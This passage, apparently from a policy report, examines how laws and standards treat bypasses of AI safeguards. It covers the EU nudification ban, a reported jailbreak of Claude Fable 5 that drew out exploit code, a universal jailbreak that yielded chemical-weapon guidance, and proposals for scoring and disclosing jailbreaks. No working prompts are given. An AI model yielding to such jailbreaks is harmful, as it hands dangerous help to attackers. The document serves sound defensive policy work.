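The US *Take It Down Act*, signed in May 2025, deals with such images after someone publishes them. It makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images, including realistic AI-made ones, without consent. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, and to make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. This is an exception in the US, which usually leaves moderation to platforms. But an altered copy may require a new request, and the removal duty does not apply to making the image. At the estimated rate, Grok would have made over half a million more images during the 48 hours a platform has to remove one.

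Britain has introduced new offences for making or supplying software that creates fake intimate images, and the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gives police guidance on them. Like EPA's campaign against sellers of defeat devices, this focus on tools works best when the product has one obvious purpose.

### How the EU ban treats a bypassed system

EU lawmakers agreed in May 2026 to ban AI "nudification" after what Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) describes as global outrage over Grok. The ban has applied since 2 December (European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026)). It covers child sexual abuse material and realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person who has not explicitly consented. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 percent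 of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, it is whichever is lower (Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026)).

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) bans a provider from offering a system in either of two cases. One is simple: the system's intended purpose is to make the forbidden material. The other can catch a general-purpose chatbot or image generator, and has three conditions:

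1. The system's design, capabilities or features make the forbidden material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome".
2. Users can get that outcome without "significant technical modification".
3. The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent the outcome reliably, allowing for foreseeable misuse, and to correct misuse that someone observes or reports.

A successful bypass is therefore not a breach in itself. The provider breaks the law if its safeguards were inadequate against bypasses it could have foreseen, or if it fails to respond when one comes to light. Under Recital 12, part of the regulation's introductory text, adequate safeguards must match the state of the art. They must also demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood, even allowing for foreseeable circumvention that needs no significant technical modification, which includes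 jailbreaks. Because safeguards must meet both requirements, a provider cannot excuse a weakness by showing that the whole industry shares it, as in *The T.J. Hooper*. Recitals are not binding, but they guide courts, and this one is unusually clear.

| Situation | Likely result for the provider |
|---|---|
| An app exists to undress people without their consent | Banned |
| A general image generator reliably does so on a plain request | Banned |
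| One user defeats up-to-date safeguards with a new jailbreak, and the provider fixes it | Lawful |
| The jailbreak is public, and the provider has left it working | Probably banned |
| Someone retrains an open-weight model to remove its safeguards | Unclear |

The last case depends on the meaning of "significant technical modification", which the regulation does not define. Retraining a model is a technical modification, but it may not be a significant one, since people have reversed a model's safety training for less than the price of a phone. The recital says that corrective measures must be reasonable given how the provider released the system, and mentions open-source releases. This suggests that lawmakers did not expect developers to repair copies they no longer control.

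The ban covers only some users. The regulation forbids a "deployer" to use any system to make the material, and the recital expressly includes deployers who circumvent safeguards. But the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people using AI for personal, non-professional activity. The ban therefore covers a photographer's studio that bypasses a filter but probably not a teenager who does so at home, leaving only criminal law to deal with the teenager.

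The regulation sets no pass rate and no deadline for fixing a reported bypass. Guidelines may fill some of these gaps. The Commission is consulting on a draft until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). For now, a provider that takes a month to fix a bypass can't be sure whether it has broken the law.

### Free expression and privacy

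Age checks make adults identify themselves, or at least show their faces, before reading things they may legally read. Ofcom responds that a check need only establish that someone is old enough, not who they are, and that data protection law applies to whatever the provider collects. Australia goes further by barring platforms from making government ID the only option and requiring them to destroy information collected for the check once they have used it.

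These are good rules, but they depend on every contractor following them. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord disclosed that hackers might have obtained about 70,000 users' ID photographs from a company that handled its customer support. Users had sent many of these photographs to appeal against decisions about their age. Mistakes by a less intrusive check had led people to hand over more sensitive data, so a regulator should count such mistakes as a harm to privacy as well as an inconvenience.

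Civil liberties groups warned that people would use the Take It Down Act's 48-hour removal deadline to suppress lawful images, because a platform with so little time to decide will usually delete. Congress required a signed request and a statement of good faith, but it also protected platforms that remove lawful material in good faith, which makes deletion the safe choice. The Digital Services Act handles this problem better by requiring platforms to tell users why they removed something and let them appeal.

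Recital 14 of the EU regulation defends the nudification ban as a justified interference with free expression because the ban covers only realistic images of identifiable people, excludes consensual images, and general-purpose providers need only take "reasonable and adequate" measures. This reasoning is persuasive for nude images, where the forbidden category is narrow, but would be less persuasive for requests about chemistry or computer security, where legitimate and harmful questions look alike.

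The privacy objection is harder to answer. In *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, Kitson (2026) mentions abuse detection among the expected safeguards, and detecting abuse means examining what people ask for. Recital 12 calls for "full compliance" with privacy law but does not specify how much of a conversation a provider may keep, or for how long.

### The five questions, for platforms

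1. Most of these laws hold the platform responsible for its users' evasion and leave the users alone. Australia does so explicitly. Laws on sexual images also punish the people who publish them or supply the tools.

2. Users and victims often learn of a bypass first. Facebook heard about the Christchurch broadcast from a user after it was over. Regulators depend on what platforms disclose, and eSafety had to issue 23 legally binding demands for information in its first months.

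3. Platforms can block a known file within minutes. The EU needed about 11 months from the Grok episode to a ban in force, which is quick for legislation but far slower than the spread of a new trick.

4. Honest users bear much of the cost, through age checks, wrongful removals and lost privacy. Platforms pay for moderators, audits and software, and small ones have fewer users over whom to spread the expense.

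5. Australia has the best evidence, because eSafety surveyed families before the rule began. Account ownership fell by about a fifth and overall use by about a twentieth. Some children moved. Use of Pinterest, which the regulator had not classed as restricted, rose from 16.6 to 21.8 percent. In Britain, VPN figures show that some evasion rose, but not how many children the checks kept out. The nudification ban is too new to judge.

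### What an AI rule can borrow

Regulators should first check that a safeguard works on people who aren't trying to defeat it. Grok complied with plain requests, and half the Australian children who kept accounts said no platform had checked their age. Testers using ordinary accounts can find failures like these in an afternoon, and developers have no good excuse for them.

For users who do make an effort to evade safeguards, the EU ban has the best wording so far, since it combines prevention with correction and calls for providers to anticipate jailbreaks. It has no deadline, and an AI standard should add one. Forty-eight hours is too short for retraining a model, but it is reasonable for restricting the affected capability after a credible report of a serious bypass. The developer could then take longer to develop a permanent fix.

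The standard should also require developers to limit how often a user can retry. After several blocked requests for the same dangerous help, the developer could slow the account down or have a person review it. This would make jailbreaks harder to find without causing more refusals for other users. It would be less effective against someone with many accounts, so the developer would also need to look for accounts that act together.

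A regulator that publishes a code should offer developers the certainty that the British system provides, but should end the legal protection for using a measure once it announces that users can easily defeat that measure. The announcement could take effect within days, while the regulator consults on a replacement. Otherwise a developer could comply by running a filter that its users easily bypass.

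Finally, the law must let people test safeguards against the worst material. Recital 13 of the EU regulation accepts red-teaming for child sexual abuse material as legitimate where national law provides a defence. Without such a defence, a developer testing its safeguard could commit a crime if the safeguard failed and the system generated the material.

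## Judging how serious a new jailbreak is

A 48-hour deadline for serious bypasses works only if someone can tell which bypasses are serious. In June 2026 the US government and Anthropic disagreed about this, and Anthropic's newest public model went offline for two and a half weeks.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted organisations could use it for defensive security work under the Project Glasswing programme.

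Researchers at Amazon then found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. After learning of their report, the government issued an export-control directive on 12 June that barred all foreign nationals from both models, wherever they lived. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone, as its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains.

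The government said little in public about its reasons. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and officials had offered only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, reported a senior official's complaint that the company's "recklessness" in addressing vulnerabilities had damaged the government's trust. The complaint was as much about Anthropic's conduct as about the jailbreak, so a severity score could not have resolved it. In remarks quoted by CyberScoop, Senator Mark Warner pointed to the administration's open hostility to Anthropic and asked whether the decision rested on objective security concerns.

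The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after a review, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026). Fable 5 returned the next day, and *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) described the arrangement as a fragile truce.

### What the jailbreak gave an attacker

Anthropic's main defence was a comparison with other models. It found that many less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, at least eight, could also reproduce the exploit code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and fairly old model.

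The best-known outside critic of the directive was Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and co-wrote the international standards for disclosing software vulnerabilities. Anthropic had shown her the Amazon report privately. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris argued that the model had done ordinary defensive work, which she did not consider a bypass. Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that Moussouris found the jailbreak easy but thought Fable's value to defenders outweighed the risk. Dozens of security experts signed an open letter against the controls, but Moussouris says they had not yet read the report. Their support is therefore evidence of how much they valued the models, not independent evidence about the jailbreak.

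The comparison is good evidence that the results in the report gave attackers nothing new, but weaker evidence about what else the technique could do. According to Moussouris, the Amazon researchers used code whose flaws were either publicly known or planted for the test. If weaker models can find those flaws too, the test can't show whether the technique would unlock abilities that only Fable has. Anthropic says the technique did not unlock such abilities. Anthropic also says that the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards and found them extremely strong.

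Moussouris also predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour, and that trying would make the model worse for defenders. She was too pessimistic about the fix. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, and says the rare answers that get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker. But she was right that the model would become worse for defenders, since the classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. In a July follow-up, she complained of "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders". Anthropic gave no percentage for the increase in harmless requests flagged, so outsiders cannot judge whether the fix was worthwhile.

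### Why counting bypasses isn't enough

Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. It calls this extra zone a *safety margin*, and made Fable 5's much larger than any earlier model's. Below universal jailbreaks, it distinguishes two less serious kinds:

- A *minor* jailbreak gets a user into the safety margin, or sometimes into ambiguous territory, but not to the core harmful behaviour.
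- A *narrow harmful* jailbreak unlocks some specific harmful behaviour.

Anthropic put every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by the end of June in the minor category.

A standard that counted bypasses without weighing their severity would penalise more cautious developers, because blocking a wider range of requests creates more ways to commit a minor bypass. Suppose one developer blocks only requests for working exploits, and another also blocks most requests to look for vulnerabilities. A user who gets the second model to find a simple flaw has bypassed a safeguard, but the first model would have answered the same request without any bypass.

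Anthropic objected to the directive on similar grounds. It argued that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would halt nearly all new releases, because every safeguard in the industry has such weaknesses. But it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in statute.

### Anthropic's draft severity scale

After the controls ended, Anthropic published a draft *Cyber Jailbreak Severity* (CJS) scale, developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Scorers rate a jailbreak on four axes. The first two measure what it gives an attacker, and the other two measure how soon it could cause harm.

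| Axis | What it measures | What scores high | What scores low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Expert-level output, or much faster work for experts, with severe consequences | Output that widely available tools already provide |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack it works on | Many distinct ones | A single vulnerability |
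| Ease of weaponization | How much effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into an attack | Success on the first or second try | Skilled prompting and many retries |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could obtain the technique | Already public, or nearly as easy to find | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter who keeps it secret |

The scoring goes in this order:

1. Score the capability gain. If it is zero, stop and record the jailbreak as CJS-0.
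2. Otherwise, score the other three axes and add up all four.
3. Convert the total into a provisional level: CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical).
4. Raise the level if the calculation understates the danger. Nobody may lower it.

The draft gives three examples of reasons to raise a jailbreak's severity level. The jailbreak may have produced one output that is alarming on its own, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software. It may exploit a basic ability of the model that will take a long time to patch. Or it may combine with other unpatched jailbreaks into something worse.

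Adding the scores looks odd at first, since the expected harm from a jailbreak should depend on likelihood multiplied by damage, as in Judge Hand's formula. But Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If each point on any axis multiplies the expected harm by the same factor k, then

expected harm = h × k^(g + b + w + d)

where g, b, w and d are the four scores and h is a constant. Under that assumption, jailbreaks with equal totals are equally harmful, so adding is the right thing to do.

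The formula also shows why the scale needs its stopping rule. When g is zero, the expected harm is still positive, and a useless jailbreak that everybody knows could get a fairly high total score from the other axes. The Amazon technique soon became public, so it would have scored highly on discoverability. But if Anthropic's comparison is right, the technique's capability gain was zero and it belongs at CJS-0.

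The assumption of a constant factor is doubtful, though. A narrow, expert-level jailbreak known to one discreet researcher could get the same total as a popular one that helps slightly with many tasks, and most regulators would worry more about the first if it leaked. The capability-gain rating also gives more weight to helping experts than to helping novices. This is reasonable for hacking, where a novice with a mediocre tool does limited damage, but it would be a mistake to copy it for biological weapons, where the main fear is often that a model lets many more people do what only experts can do now.

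The ban on lowering a score stops a developer from explaining away an embarrassing result after calculating it. But the developer can still get the result it wants by choosing low scores on the individual axes beforehand. Capability gain is the most tempting axis to score low, because a zero there ends the process.

### How severity can fall without a repair

Anthropic illustrates the first axis with Log4Shell, a vulnerability in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. It imagines users jailbreaking an AI model to find this flaw at different times. In December 2021, the jailbreak is serious, assuming no other tool could find the flaw. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak drops to CJS-0, even though the model does the same thing and nobody has repaired its safeguards.

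This is the right way to decide what to fix first. A developer with two open jailbreaks should spend its time on the one that gives attackers something they don't already have. But using a falling score to judge whether the developer did its job causes two problems.

Delay can lower a jailbreak's severity rating. If a developer leaves a jailbreak open for six months, competitors' models may catch up, and a failure that was serious when reported may then be rated informational. A standard should therefore record the severity on the date the developer received the report, and judge the response against that. Later scores can still guide the remaining work, but they must be able to rise as well, since a secret technique may leak and become easy to obtain.

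The other problem is the choice of comparison. As *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* showed, some leading models are easy to jailbreak. If scorers compare a jailbroken model with other models that are just as easy to jailbreak, two careless developers can each cite the other's product and both report no capability gain. Both would be correct about the harm, since an attacker who loses one model can use the other. But neither would have a reason to improve, and *The T.J. Hooper* shows why a court should not accept the excuse. For legal purposes, scorers should compare the jailbroken model only with what other tools provide without a bypass. Anthropic used this stricter comparison in its first statement on Fable 5, saying that other public models could find the flaws without a bypass.

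### What the software industry's score gets wrong

Security teams have scored software flaws for two decades with the *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, or CVSS, which gives each flaw a number from 0 to 10. Most published figures are *base scores*, which describe the flaw itself and leave out whether anyone is exploiting it. In version 3.1, the base score of a flaw whose damage stays within the affected program is

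impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]

exploitability = 8.22 × V × X × R × U

score = impact + exploitability, rounded up to one decimal place, with a maximum of 10

C, I and A describe the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, and each is 0, 0.22 or 0.56. The other four letters describe how an attacker reaches the program, how complex the attack is, what access it requires, and whether a user has to help. As with CJS, a flaw with no impact scores zero no matter how easy it is to exploit.

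Heartbleed, found in 2014, let attackers read passwords and secret keys from many of the web's secure servers. It caused a total loss of confidentiality (C = 0.56) but did not directly alter data or stop the servers, so its impact is 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.60. It also gets the maximum 3.89 for ease of exploitation. The total rounds up to 7.5, which is "high" but not "critical". The version of the scoring system in use in 2014 gave it only 5.0. A flaw in an obscure program that leaked everything the program held would also score 7.5, because the formula doesn't include how many people use the software or what attackers could do with the leaked data.

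CVSS has other well-known weaknesses. Its base scores don't fall as defences improve, so Log4Shell still has a 10. Trained analysts often score the same flaw differently. The decimal point makes a score look like a measurement, but the weights reflect the designers' judgement. Version 4.0, published in 2023, replaced the formula with a table built from experts' comparisons, but analysts still have to choose the inputs. Organisations can adjust a score for current threats and their own systems, but many skip that work and use the base score to rank what to repair first, although it was never meant for that.

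| | CVSS base score | Draft CJS scale |
|---|---|---|
| What gets a score | A flaw in software | A technique for bypassing safeguards |
| Comparison with other tools | None | Central, through capability gain |
| Change over time | Normally fixed | Falls as other tools catch up, rises if the technique spreads |
| Precision | One decimal place | Five broad levels |
| Discretion | Separate adjustments for threats and local conditions | Upward only |

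The CJS scale avoids the false precision and the fixed score. Scorers will probably still disagree, since comparing a model with every other available tool takes more judgement than deciding whether an attacker needs a password.

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* also draws lessons from two newer systems. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System estimates the probability that someone will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization replaces the numerical score with a decision tree that ends in an action, such as monitoring the flaw or fixing it at once. A decision tree would be easy to adapt for jailbreaks, but a prediction system would be much harder because it needs a large shared record of past attacks, and most records of jailbreaks are in developers' private logs.

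### The Frontier Model Forum's proposal

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own rating system. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, describes it as similar in style to CVSS, with grades for capability gain, scope, and how easy a jailbreak is to deploy. These closely match three of the axes in Anthropic's draft, so the proposal seems to build on that approach more than compete with it.

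The more important change is in who backs the scale. OpenAI belongs to the Frontier Model Forum but was not among the partners Anthropic named for its draft. If the main developers adopt one scale, a regulator can compare their reports, and a researcher whose jailbreak works on several models won't face a different definition of "severe" at each company. But the Forum's members make the products that would be graded. That is acceptable for drafting a scale, because their expertise is valuable and others can criticise the result, but it would be a poor arrangement for settling a dispute about one member's score.

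### Finding somewhere to report a jailbreak

Nobody can score a jailbreak that is never reported. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that researchers often have nowhere safe to report jailbreaks. Gleave runs FAR.AI, and Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks as an independent researcher.

They found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered any concrete route. Both companies ran programmes that rewarded researchers for finding jailbreaks that produced help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and researchers had to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's terms barred participants from discussing even repaired jailbreaks without its consent. It was unclear whether a participant whose jailbreak worked on several companies' models could warn the other companies.

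Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI excluded jailbreaks from any programmes they had for reporting security flaws. Google directed people to the feedback buttons in its products, which have no place to explain a method. SpaceXAI gave an email address. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on making a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

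Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is much better. It pays nothing, but anyone can submit without a non-disclosure agreement, tell other affected developers, and publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to government pressure after the suspension. Their reason is that Anthropic kept its weapons programme closed, although the risk there is no smaller.

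Some developers may prefer not to receive reports, because a written warning can later help a plaintiff prove negligence. If the duty of care depends on what a developer knew, the developer has a reason not to read reports. The law can remove that reason by requiring an open reporting channel and treating the developer as having read everything sent through it.

The draft CJS severity scale gives a technique a discoverability score of zero if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. This is sensible while the developer works on a fix. But a developer could use a permanent non-disclosure agreement to keep the score low, even though another researcher or a criminal may find the same technique at any time. Confidentiality should lower the score only for a limited time, perhaps 90 days.

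### Who should assign the score

Developers usually grade jailbreaks themselves, often with criteria they don't publish. They have the logs, know the model best and can start within minutes. But they also have reasons to choose a low score, because it avoids bad publicity, an expensive repair and evidence for a future lawsuit. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that developers contest severity ratings even from FAR.AI, which tests models for many of them before release.

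Other scorers have interests too. Researchers may want a high score for the reward or the attention. A government may be too cautious, or may dislike the company. Commercial testing firms are used to the work. One of them, 0DIN, runs a reward programme for AI vulnerabilities and scores hundreds of submissions a month with its own CVSS-like system, which suggests outside scoring is practical at scale. But 0DIN also offers a scanner that checks models for weaknesses, so it has some interest in making jailbreaks look serious.

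Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would receive reports, grade them on a common scale, warn every affected developer and the government at the same time, and arrange publication after a fix. They based the idea on the CERT Coordination Center, which has done similar work for software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, university researchers released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI into the center's process, though developers do not have to cooperate. Until a clearinghouse exists, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish their criteria and let an independent expert hear appeals.

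The clearinghouse is the best of these options, but it would be too slow as the only scorer. The developer should assign a provisional score within a day of receiving a credible report and act on that score. The clearinghouse should then assign the final score. A fixed levy on developers should fund the clearinghouse, so that its income doesn't depend on the results. It should not use testers who also work for the developer concerned, a rule that would often exclude FAR.AI. The government could ask for a higher score but would have to give written reasons, which Anthropic says it did not get in June.

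A developer that claims zero capability gain should have to prove it by naming the tools it used for comparison, showing that they produce equivalent results without a bypass, and repeating the jailbreak on harder tasks than those in the original report. Testing harder tasks would have answered the main question that Anthropic's published comparison left open. The clearinghouse should also publish how often each developer's provisional score was lower than the final one, since thirty low scores in a row, unlike a single one, would be hard to explain as honest mistakes.

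Before any law relies on such a scale, several teams should score the same set of old jailbreaks without seeing each other's answers. If their scores regularly differed by two levels, the developer's obligations would depend mostly on which team received the report.

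## Tightening the standard over time

A severity score can determine how quickly a developer must deal with one jailbreak, but it does not change the standard. Tightening the standard requires a ratchet, and drafters have tied ratchets to a calendar, the results of the best firms, attacks, and periodic reviews of the technology.

### Steps on a calendar

The EU has lowered the nitrogen oxide limit for new diesel cars in steps, each with a starting date that carmakers knew well in advance.

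| Standard | Start date for new types of diesel car | Limit (mg/km) | Years since the previous step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euro 3 | January 2000 | 500 | 4 |
| Euro 4 | January 2005 | 250 | 5 |
| Euro 5 | September 2009 | 180 | 4.7 |
| Euro 6 | September 2014 | 80 | 5 |
| Euro 7 | November 2026 | 80 | 12.2 |

The EU limit on nitrogen oxides from diesel cars fell by 84 percent in under 15 years, but diesels sold between 2007 and 2018 emitted on average about three times the permitted amount on the road. The clearest improvement came in 2017, when the EU introduced a road test and kept the limit at 80 mg/km.

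A distant deadline gives firms time to develop ways to comply. The EU announced a carbon dioxide standard for cars in 2007 and made it binding in 2015, according to MIT. Using data up to 2011, Reynaert (2020) found in *Abatement Strategies and the Cost of Environmental Regulation* that carmakers had already cut their official emissions by 14 percent. They did so partly by gaming the test and partly with better technology, and the standard missed its emission target. The American record is more encouraging. *Linking Induced Technological Change, Competitiveness and Environmental Regulation* concludes from carmakers' patent applications that US limits enacted between 1970 and 1998 induced innovation. In 1970 Congress demanded cuts of about 90 percent, which no carmaker then knew how to make, and it later postponed the deadlines more than once.

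For AI safeguards, a fixed schedule for tightening the standard would mostly be guesswork. In the UK AI Security Institute's comparison, the time an expert needed to jailbreak a leading system rose fortyfold between two releases six months apart, an increase no drafter would have scheduled. The next scheduled increase could just as easily be impossible to meet. But a schedule has one advantage over the alternatives, because a firm that does well doesn't get a harder target as a result.

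### Floors set by the best performers

The American rule on toxic air pollutants, in the Clean Air Act since 1990, takes its limits from what some plants already achieve:

1. EPA groups similar plants, such as cement kilns, into a category and collects data on their emissions.
2. It averages the emissions of the best-performing 12 percent of existing plants. This average is the floor, and the limit for existing plants cannot be weaker, whatever it costs to meet.
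3. It decides whether to go further, and at this stage it does consider cost.
4. Existing plants usually get up to three years to comply. New plants must do at least as well as the best-controlled similar plant.

In a category of 50 plants, the best 12 percent is six. If those six emit 2, 2, 3, 3, 4 and 4 grams per tonne of product, the floor is 3 grams, and the two plants emitting 4 have to improve along with the other 44.

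Firms can hardly call such a limit impossible, since some plants already meet it. The method works less well in a small industry, and few companies build frontier AI models. For categories of fewer than 30 plants, EPA averages the best five. FAR.AI's leaderboard covered only four current models, so a best-five rule would count them all, including the two that an expert jailbroke with 231 and 385 of 500 combinations. The average across the four is 154, so a developer could comply while almost a third of the expert's combinations still worked. A floor for AI should therefore be based on the best one or two products.

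EPA also sets the floor separately for each pollutant. The plants with the lowest mercury emissions may not have the lowest acid gas emissions, so there may be no plant that meets every limit. Industry objected, but a federal appeals court upheld the method in 2016. An AI regulator could make the same mistake by combining one developer's resistance to jailbreaks with another's low rate of false refusals, so it should take both figures from the same product.

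Under Japan's Top Runner programme, which began in 1999, officials find the most efficient refrigerator or air conditioner on the market, allow for expected technical progress, and set a target for a date three to ten years away. Each maker has to meet the target on average, weighted by sales, so it can still sell some inefficient models. Averaging makes sense for electricity but would be a bad way to judge safeguards, because people looking for forbidden help would pick the weakest model in the range.

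The energy efficiency of refrigerators in Japan improved by about 55 percent between 1998 and 2004. Officials had expected about 30 percent. Some of the improvement appeared only in the official test, which Japan revised in 2006 because its figures were well below the energy that refrigerators used in people's homes.

### A catalogue of known attacks

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ties its ratchet to attacks. In November 2021 it set up a catalogue of *known exploited vulnerabilities* and ordered civilian federal agencies to fix everything in it. Under CISA's *BOD 22-01*, the directive that created the catalogue, a software flaw had to meet three criteria for entry:

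1. It has a number in the public register of software flaws.
2. Reliable evidence shows that attackers have exploited it.
3. A clear remedy exists, such as an update from the vendor.

CISA aimed to list a flaw within 24 hours of getting evidence that attackers had exploited it. Agencies then had two weeks to fix it, or six months if its CVE number dated from before 2021. CISA granted no waivers, so an agency that could not fix a system in time had to take it off the network.

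The criteria save a lot of work because attackers have exploited less than 4 percent of known flaws, but they also mean the rule always starts late. According to CISA, attackers were using 42 percent of the exploited flaws on the day of disclosure and half within two days.

The catalogue's effect on patching is better documented than the effect of most rules in this field. *KEV Catalog Reaches 1000* (Goldstein, Cardona and Beardsley, 2023), written for CISA, reported that the share of listed flaws left open for 45 days or more had fallen by 72 percent at federal agencies and by 31 percent at the state and local governments and infrastructure operators that CISA scans but cannot order to patch. The difference is a rough estimate of what the legal duty added, although the two groups have different budgets and CISA was assessing its own programme.

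Edwards (2024), in *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog*, used internet scans of more than a million organisations by the security company Bitsight. Organisations resolved half of the flaws listed in the catalog within 175 days, but took 621 days to resolve half of the unlisted ones. Listing cannot explain all of this gap, because the criteria select flaws that have a remedy and that people are already worried about. Goldstein and colleagues put the average difference at only nine days, so the size of the gap depends on which organisations and flaws one counts. More usefully, Edwards also compared organisations and found that federal agencies were 63 percent more likely than others to meet the deadlines, even though missing one carried no penalty, as SecurityWeek notes in *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*.

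Since then the workload has become more than staff can handle. A Verizon study of more than 13,000 organisations found that they fully fixed 26 percent of listed flaws in 2025, down from 38 percent the year before, according to CyberScoop. The median time for a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. In practice the catalogue could only grow, because CISA removed an entry only if the vendor's update did more damage than the flaw, and put it back once the vendor had corrected the update.

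CISA replaced the directive on 10 June 2026. According to Inside Privacy, the new one sets priorities by whether outsiders can reach the system, whether the flaw is in the catalogue, whether an attacker can automate the whole attack, and whether the attack would give total or only partial control. The deadlines are 3, 14 or 60 days, and some minor flaws can wait until the system's next major upgrade. An agency has three days if the answers on all four points are the worst ones (Smith, 2026, *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk*). CISA (2026) gives as one reason that AI may shorten the time between the release of a patch and the first attack.

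The revision made the rule stricter in some ways and looser in others, which is necessary when the list is long. It also lets the deadline vary with the circumstances. For example, an agency that takes a vulnerable system off the public internet may get more time.

Two of the original criteria would have to change for AI. A regulator cannot wait for evidence that somebody has used a jailbreak to build a chemical weapon, so a tester's demonstration should be enough to list it, perhaps at or above a set severity level. A jailbreak should also be listed whether or not a fix exists. The agencies that follow CISA's list depend on vendors for updates, but an AI developer writes its own. If listing required a fix, the developer could keep a jailbreak off the list by not looking for a fix.

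### Reviewing the state of the art

Tightening a standard can also depend on judgement. Under EU law on industrial emissions, officials, industry and environmental groups agree on the "best available techniques" for each industry. The Commission aims to revise them every eight years, and national authorities then have four years to bring existing plants' permits into line. A technique that appears just after a review may therefore take twelve years to become compulsory. The Clean Air Act also requires EPA to review its toxic pollutant standards every eight years, but EPA has often missed the deadline and acted only after somebody sued.

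Eight years ago, ChatGPT was still four years from release. For AI safeguards, a review every six months would be more realistic, and the regulator would need a permanent technical staff for it. This ratchet is the only one of the four that can account for a safeguard nobody has deployed yet. It is also the easiest to neglect, because no date, competitor or attack forces a decision.

### The ratchet effect

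Any standard that tightens in response to a firm's own results gives the firm a reason to do worse. *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (Weitzman, 1980) describes the use of current performance to set future targets as an almost universal feature of economic planning. Economists call the resulting loss of effort the *ratchet effect*.

Suppose a developer can make its safeguards more robust than the standard requires. Doing so earns it 10 this year, say from business customers who want a safer product. The regulator notices what is possible and raises the target, which costs the developer 15 next year. Let d be the weight that the developer gives to next year's money compared with this year's. It holds back if

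15 × d > 10

which means if d is more than two thirds. Most firms would count next year's money at 90 percent or so, and would therefore hold back.

If the target is instead the average of five developers' results, one developer's improvement moves it a fifth as much, so that developer loses only 3 next year. The developer goes ahead, because 3 × d exceeds 10 only if d is above 3.3.

Averaging stops helping if all five developers improve, because the target then rises by the full amount and each of them loses 15 after all. At d = 0.9 each gains 10 and loses 13.5, so the five would be better off agreeing not to improve. Carmakers have made such an agreement. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for colluding with Daimler to avoid competing on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by revealing the cartel. AI developers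 have good reasons to share information about attacks, but competition authorities should be suspicious if they also agree on how strong their safeguards need to be.

The result also depends on how long the harder target lasts. If the developer loses 3 in each of the next five years and gains only once, its losses total about 11 at d = 0.9, and it again does better by holding back. If the target is set by the single best product, as in Japan, the leader bears the whole 15.

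*Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1983) explains the source of the problem with a model in which a planner deals with a firm over two periods. The firm knows whether it is highly productive, but the planner knows only the probability that it is.

1. The planner offers a reward that depends on output.
2. The firm decides how much to produce.
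3. The planner uses the result to revise its estimate of the firm's productivity, and offers a new reward scheme.
4. The firm produces again.

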